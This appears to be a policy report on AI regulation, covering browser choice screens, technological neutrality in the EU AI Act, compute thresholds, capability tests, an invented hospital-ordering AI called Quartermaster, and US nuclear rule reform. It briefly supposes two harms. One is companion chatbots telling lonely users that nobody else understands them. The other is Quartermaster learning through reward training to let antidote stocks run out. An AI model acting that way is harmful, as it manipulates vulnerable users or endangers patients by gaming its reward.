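| Who saw the screen | Anyone opening Safari after a software update | Mainly people setting up new or reset devices that had Chrome as the default |
| Could users skip it? | Yes at first, but not from iOS 18.2 | No |
| What stayed on the home screen | From iOS 18.2, a newly downloaded choice replaced Safari | Chrome usually stayed in place |
| Effect on Firefox use | Up 113% | Up 12% |

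Apple released iOS 18.2 in December 2024 and showed the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default. The monthly estimates imply that iPhone use of Firefox was about 59% higher in the tenth month than it would otherwise have been, and about 98% higher in the thirteenth. The timing suggests that the stricter screen, the repeat showing or both increased Firefox use substantially. Mozilla has an interest in the result because it makes Firefox, and it supplied the data and employs two of the researchers, but the comparison with countries outside the EU is sound.

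The effect on market share was much smaller than one might expect from these percentages. Firefox averaged 4.8 million daily mobile users in the EU over the study period, so the combined long-run increase of 26% is very roughly a million more daily users in a population of about 450 million. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* gives a larger number, but some people who select a browser don't use it every day, and others would have installed it anyway. Techzine reported that the small browser Aloha had gained 250% more users in the first month, but that is also weak evidence about its market share.

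Akesson and colleagues had no data on other browsers, so they couldn't measure how much share Chrome or Safari lost. Vasquez Duque (2026), in *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, argues that people have misread an earlier study of Android choice screens as proof that such screens can significantly reduce a dominant company's share.

Some companies responded to the Act by withholding features. The Act requires Apple to let competitors' products work with parts of its system, and in June 2024 Apple said it would delay several new features in the EU. Its Apple Intelligence tools reached European iPhones in spring 2025, but by that September Europeans still couldn't use iPhone Mirroring, which shows and controls a phone on a Mac. Apple said that opening these features to competitors could endanger users' privacy and security, while the European Commission said companies could comply without lowering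 their standards. The Act clearly affected the product Europeans got, but no independent measurement shows that the delay made them safer.

Google also changed how maps appear in its European search results. Akesson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pape and Rossi, which found little evidence that traffic to competing map services increased.

### When an AI product complies only on the screen

Regulators were worried about how people came to use a particular browser, and a choice screen can address that directly. A cookie banner is less effective because the tracking happens out of users' sight, and a site can get a valid consent click while collecting just as much data. Many of the risks from AI companions also arise out of users' sight, in what the developer trained the model to say and what the software remembers.

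A companion app could meet several of the duties in current chatbot laws by reminding users every three hours that it is AI, showing a hotline number when someone mentions suicide, and asking for a date of birth at sign-up. Its model could still tell a lonely user that nobody else understands them, and a 12-year-old could still sign up by entering a false date of birth.

A regulator could require the company to test whether such features help. For instance, the company could give randomly chosen groups of adults different reminders, then compare how long they used the app and whether they became more dependent on it. If the groups behaved alike, the regulator would know to look at the model's training and memory instead of asking for a larger notice.

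## Can rules be written that favour no architecture?

A regulator who wants to control how a company trains its chatbot has to describe the training in law, and any description fits some systems better than others. The usual answer is technological neutrality, the principle that EU legislators brought into the AI Act from telecoms law. People who study the Act disagree about whether it follows this principle and whether it should.

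### The dispute over the AI Act

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that parts of the Act risk locking in particular technologies and ways of doing business. The Act divides the industry into companies that provide models, those that build systems around them, and those that use those systems. Real products often don't fit this division neatly. One product may combine several models, some of them trained on the output of others. A cloud platform that offers hundreds of models has no clear place in the scheme, although it could do a lot to monitor risks.

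Meyers and his co-authors therefore want "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one way of dividing the work between companies without a good reason, such as keeping someone accountable. They would rely more on general duties to share information. At present, if a system built on an ordinary general-purpose model causes a serious incident, the Act doesn't require the system's provider and the model's provider to tell each other about it. They also ask the AI Office to reconsider its compute thresholds.

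Their paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon, Microsoft, the technology company TCS and the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT gave the project support or input, though the paper says they bear no responsibility for it. Amazon and Microsoft could gain from looser rules on models, but not all of the paper's advice favours them, because it would also involve large cloud platforms like theirs more in monitoring risk.

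The Act's history gives a reason to distrust strict neutrality. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no separate rules for models with many uses. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected to stricter duties for the largest models because they thought the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. Without that chapter, which was written for a specific technology, the Act would have been out of date before it took effect.

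Neutral wording can also favour whichever technology is already dominant. A duty to make a system "robust" names no technique, so someone has to work out what it requires. In the EU this is mostly the job of standards bodies. Industry experts do much of the drafting there, and are likely to describe methods their companies already use.

The chapter on general-purpose models brought a new kind of product under the law, but its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP makes the law less durable, because capable models can increasingly stay below it.

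### Broad duties about outcomes

A law could require developers to prevent certain harms without describing AI. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, came close. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid outcomes such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). The bill applied only to very large models, but a legislature could impose the same duty on every developer.

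Such a duty works best when the harm is common and easy to count. An emissions-trading scheme can let power companies choose their own technology because inspectors can measure each tonne of carbon dioxide. There is no similar count of AI catastrophes, so a judge would have to decide whether a developer's precautions had been reasonable. Judges often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry, and a developer with a familiar design would have much more established practice to cite.

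The duty also favours companies whose assets are small compared with the harm they could cause. Suppose a start-up with $2 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $10 million. If the safeguard cost $50 million, a company that considered only its own money wouldn't buy it. A large company might get similar protection by moving its riskiest work into a small subsidiary. Compulsory insurance would reduce this advantage, if insurers would sell enough of it.

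Companies would also struggle to know what the law required. Europe's high-risk rules set broad requirements and leave the details to harmonised standards. The Commission asked for those standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Legislators then amended the law to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that legislators mainly gave themselves more time.

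Broad wording can also cover far more than legislators intend. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

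### Capability tests

Regulators could instead test a model's capabilities, for example whether it can break into a computer network without help. Such tests are a more direct measure of danger than training compute. A developer would gain no regulatory advantage from choosing a sparse or distilled design if the finished model was just as capable.

The result depends on how much computation the testers use, though. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. If the testers let it make 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

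1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A test that allows only one attempt favours models that owe much of their ability to inference compute. A test of written questions would favour robots and other systems that don't take questions, because the testers might have no way to give it to them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if finding a dangerous ability brings heavier duties, companies will have a reason not to look for one. The public currently relies on companies to find most of these abilities. The regulator could run the tests itself, but it would need enough staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each model that Epoch AI had counted above the EU limit by mid-2025. If the number of models reaches the forecast 165 by the end of 2028 and the unit doesn't grow, there will be four or five models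 for each staff member.

Capability tests also make it harder for developers to plan, because they learn a model's score only after training it, and the score varies by chance. If a law covered any model that answered more than 50 of 100 questions correctly, a model with a true success rate of 48% would be covered about 31% of the time.

In its 2025 draft guidelines, the AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to reliably determine which models are general-purpose, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The European Commission has since sought outside help evaluating the safety and security of agents.

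### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying frontier AI law to companies instead of models. Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes sample wording that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion in a calendar year on advanced AI research and development. They compare this with American financial regulation. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately.

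This approach removes most of a covered company's legal reason to prefer one design over another. The company would have the same duties whether it built a sparse model, a distilled model or a team of small models. Nobody would have to decide when an update had become a new model, because the company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found. It would also report important decisions made between those dates. The law could also cover dangers outside the model, such as poor protection of a secret training method that a foreign government might steal.

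The sample wording isn't completely neutral. It describes the research as work on advanced models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", that are trained on large and varied datasets. Ineffable Intelligence, which wants its systems to learn from their own experience, could argue that it uses no such datasets.

Most of the pressure would shift from the design of models to companies' structure and accounts. Suppose a company spends $1.3 billion a year on AI, including $400 million on controlling robot arms. If the robot research doesn't count as general enough, the total falls to $900 million and the law no longer covers the company. A company could also split its research between several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to deal with this, since banking law can treat companies under common control as one. They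 add that evasion would be easy to spot among the few companies at the frontier. A large company that licensed its models from a genuinely independent start-up would be harder to deal with.

The three state frontier laws already use a revenue test for their heavier duties, but only in addition to the compute threshold. Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts, but the test favours laboratories funded by investors rather than sales. AMI Labs could spend all of the roughly $1 billion it has raised before it earned anything. A test based on research spending would come closer to measuring what a company can build.

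Under either test, most companies can tell well in advance whether the rules apply to them, because few are near the limit. The main weakness is that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their rule would be inadequate if models far behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because the most advanced models would pose additional risks.

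### A limit that moves with the frontier

A relative limit would apply extra duties to a model based on how it compares with other models. Erben and colleagues, who want compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, describe a version that adjusts automatically. The law could set the limit at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be 5 × 10^25. If another company then trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit would rise to 3 × 10^26.

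This version still measures training compute, so it favours the same sparse and distilled designs as a fixed threshold. It also favours developers who stay some way behind the leaders, however capable their models become. The model ranked 21st in 2028 might be much more dangerous than the one ranked first in 2026, but a rule covering only the top 20 wouldn't apply to it.

Limiting the list to a fixed number of models would create another problem. If five companies each had four very large models, those models would fill a list of 20, and a sixth company's best model would be left off. A list of leading developers would avoid this, since each company would take only one place.

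Developers would have much less legal certainty because their duties would depend on what their rivals did. A company could begin an expensive risk assessment and find halfway through training that it no longer needed one. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might also time their disclosures to influence the limit. A company could release several competitors from their duties by announcing an enormous training run, or leave them covered by keeping the run secret.

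One proposal is to reduce the uncertainty by reviewing the limit twice a year and publishing projections of future limits. Training runs take two to six months, so developers would have some chance to plan. If compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, each six-month review would need to allow for compute roughly doubling.

### Why Europe's limit stayed at 10^25

The fifth option is to write a number into law and let officials change it. How this affects design depends mainly on what the number measures. Raising a training compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations would preserve all the advantages of a sparse model, but those advantages would then matter to developers of larger models.

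Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) already lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object. They have three months to object and can extend that by another three.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 but preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

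In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. But the threshold was still unchanged in October, after enforcement had begun.

The Commission doesn't appear to have explained the delay publicly. Part of the reason may be the tension Bertuzzi describes between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable, since a change shortly before enforcement would have altered companies' duties while they were preparing. There are also good arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. Erben and colleagues point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same ability now takes less compute. A shortage of evaluators and society's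 growing ability to cope with older models are reasons to raise it. If the Commission had raised the threshold without improving the other criteria, it would have had to find more of the capable models below that level by itself.

Raising the threshold once wouldn't have solved the problem for long. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the time it takes to grow tenfold is

log 10 ÷ log 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years

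The Commission would therefore need to raise the threshold another tenfold about every 18 months to keep it in the same position relative to the leading models.

California's officials have less power, because in their yearly review they can only recommend that the legislature change the law. This makes the law more predictable but harder to correct. A better rule would require officials to decide by a fixed date each year, publish their reasons, and apply any new number only to training runs that start at least six months later.

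### One system under every rule

Quartermaster is an invented system that orders drugs and equipment for 2,000 hospitals. It has no chat window. The hospitals' software sends it stock levels, and it sends orders to the suppliers' software. It runs on a dense language model with 5 billion parameters, which its developer pretrained on 10 trillion tokens of general text:

6 × (5 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

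Each week the developer trains the model further on the results of its orders, using 1% of the original compute. Before placing an order, the model compares many possible plans, which takes 10 million tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 10^17 FLOP per order. Quartermaster places 100,000 orders a day, so it uses 10^22 FLOP a day on inference and matches its pretraining compute in 30 days. Its developer earns $80 million a year and spends $40 million on research.

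The system is small but could do serious harm. If the weekly training rewarded low spending too strongly, the model might learn to let stocks of rarely used antidotes run out, and it could do so in all 2,000 hospitals at once.

| Rule | Would it cover Quartermaster? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Ordinary duties probably apply; systemic-risk duties don't | A Commission decision to put the model in the systemic-risk class |
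| State frontier laws | No | More than 300 times as much training compute |
| Chatbot laws | No | Adding a companion that talks to people |
| Broad duty about outcomes | Yes | Nothing in the design |
| Capability test | Uncertain | The choice of test and how much inference the testers allow |
| Rule for developers that spend over $1 billion on research | No | Sale to a large AI company |
| Top 10 to 20 models by training compute | No | Ranking by ability instead |
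| A number that officials can update | Not at 10^25 FLOP of training compute | A new limit on inference compute |

The EU's ordinary duties probably apply because the developer trained the model on general text with more than 10^23 FLOP, so the model can likely do much more than order supplies. Those duties mainly concern documentation and copyright and do little to prevent a shortage of antidotes. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordering hospital supplies either.

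Even if every weekly update from continued learning counted towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the model would need about 62 years to reach it. The Commission could still classify it as posing systemic risk, and could consider its autonomy and reach when deciding. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach has the advantage of not depending on architecture, but the model's 2,000 hospitals are well below that number.

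A capability test has to account for the weekly updates. The model could pass in March and become dangerous in May, but running the full set of tests every week might cost more than the training. The testers would also have to let the model use 10 million tokens per task, as it does in deployment, or they would underestimate its capabilities.

The rule for large developers could cover or exempt the same software depending on who owns it. If a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI research bought Quartermaster, the system would be covered the next day. There is some justification for this, because a larger owner could sell it to many more hospitals, but the 2,000 hospitals already using it would be in no more danger than before.

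Quartermaster uses about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year on inference, so officials could catch it with a limit of 10^24. But the limit would also catch a chatbot that ran on a model of the same size and answered a billion simple questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each. A limit on the compute used for a single task would separate the two better, though a developer could respond by splitting each task into smaller ones.

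Of the five alternatives, only the broad duty about outcomes certainly applies to Quartermaster, and it gives the developer the least guidance. Legislators could make that duty more specific without describing an architecture, for instance by requiring the developer to keep a copy of each weekly version and a record of which version placed each order. After a shortage, investigators could find out when the behaviour began.

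### How the United States rewrote its nuclear rules

Nuclear regulators have already tried to replace rules built around one reactor design. Nearly all commercial power reactors in the United States have been light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools solid uranium fuel, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote many of its requirements for them. Its main rule on emergency cooling applies to reactors fuelled with uranium oxide pellets inside metal tubes, and it limits the temperature of the tubes to 2,200°F. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel circulates in the hot liquid instead of sitting in tubes, so this limit cannot apply.

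The US Navy chose the light-water reactor for submarines around 1950, and manufacturers then enlarged it for power stations. The emergency cooling rule dates from 1974, so the rules weren't the original reason for the design's success. France and Japan, which have their own regulators, also built mostly light-water reactors. But the American rules did make other designs more expensive to license, because a developer had to establish which requirements applied and then ask for exemptions from the rest.

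In January 2019, Congress ordered the NRC to write a "technology-inclusive" set of rules by the end of 2027. NRC staff completed a draft of these rules, known as Part 53, in March 2023. With its explanations, the draft ran to about 1,200 pages, partly because it offered two routes to a licence. The commissioners spent a year reviewing it and told staff to remove one of the routes. They published a revised proposal in October 2024 and the final rule in spring 2026, about seven years after Congress asked for it. Developers can still choose to use the older rules instead.

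Part 53 is organised around safety functions, such as keeping radioactive material contained, and leaves the applicant to show how its design performs them. In the 2024 proposal, much of the proof came from a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each would happen and how often each safeguard would fail. If a pipe breaks once in 100 years and the backup cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, both should happen together about once in 100,000 years.

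The same method works for any reactor, but some reactors have much better data than others. American light-water reactors have run for thousands of reactor-years, so analysts know a good deal about how often their pumps and valves fail. The developer of a molten-salt reactor has far less experience to draw on and must do more testing or accept larger margins for error. Even a rule that names no coolant therefore favours the design with the longest operating record.

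Some developers got approval without waiting for Part 53. Kairos Power applied in 2021 to build Hermes, a small test reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, and the NRC granted a construction permit under the old rules in December 2023. A commercial plant would need a more demanding review. It is too early to tell whether Part 53 will lead companies to build different or safer reactors, because no plant licensed under it has had time to operate.

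Rewriting AI law in the same way would be harder. The NRC could build its rules around the release of radiation, which engineers can measure at any reactor, but no single measure of harm would suit a chatbot, a hospital purchasing system and a robot. AI designs also change much faster than reactor designs. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month after Congress ordered the new reactor rules, so the drafters of an AI law that took as long to write would have started with GPT-2 in mind. Regulators would also need a way to approve unusual systems while they worked on the new rules, as the NRC approved Hermes.
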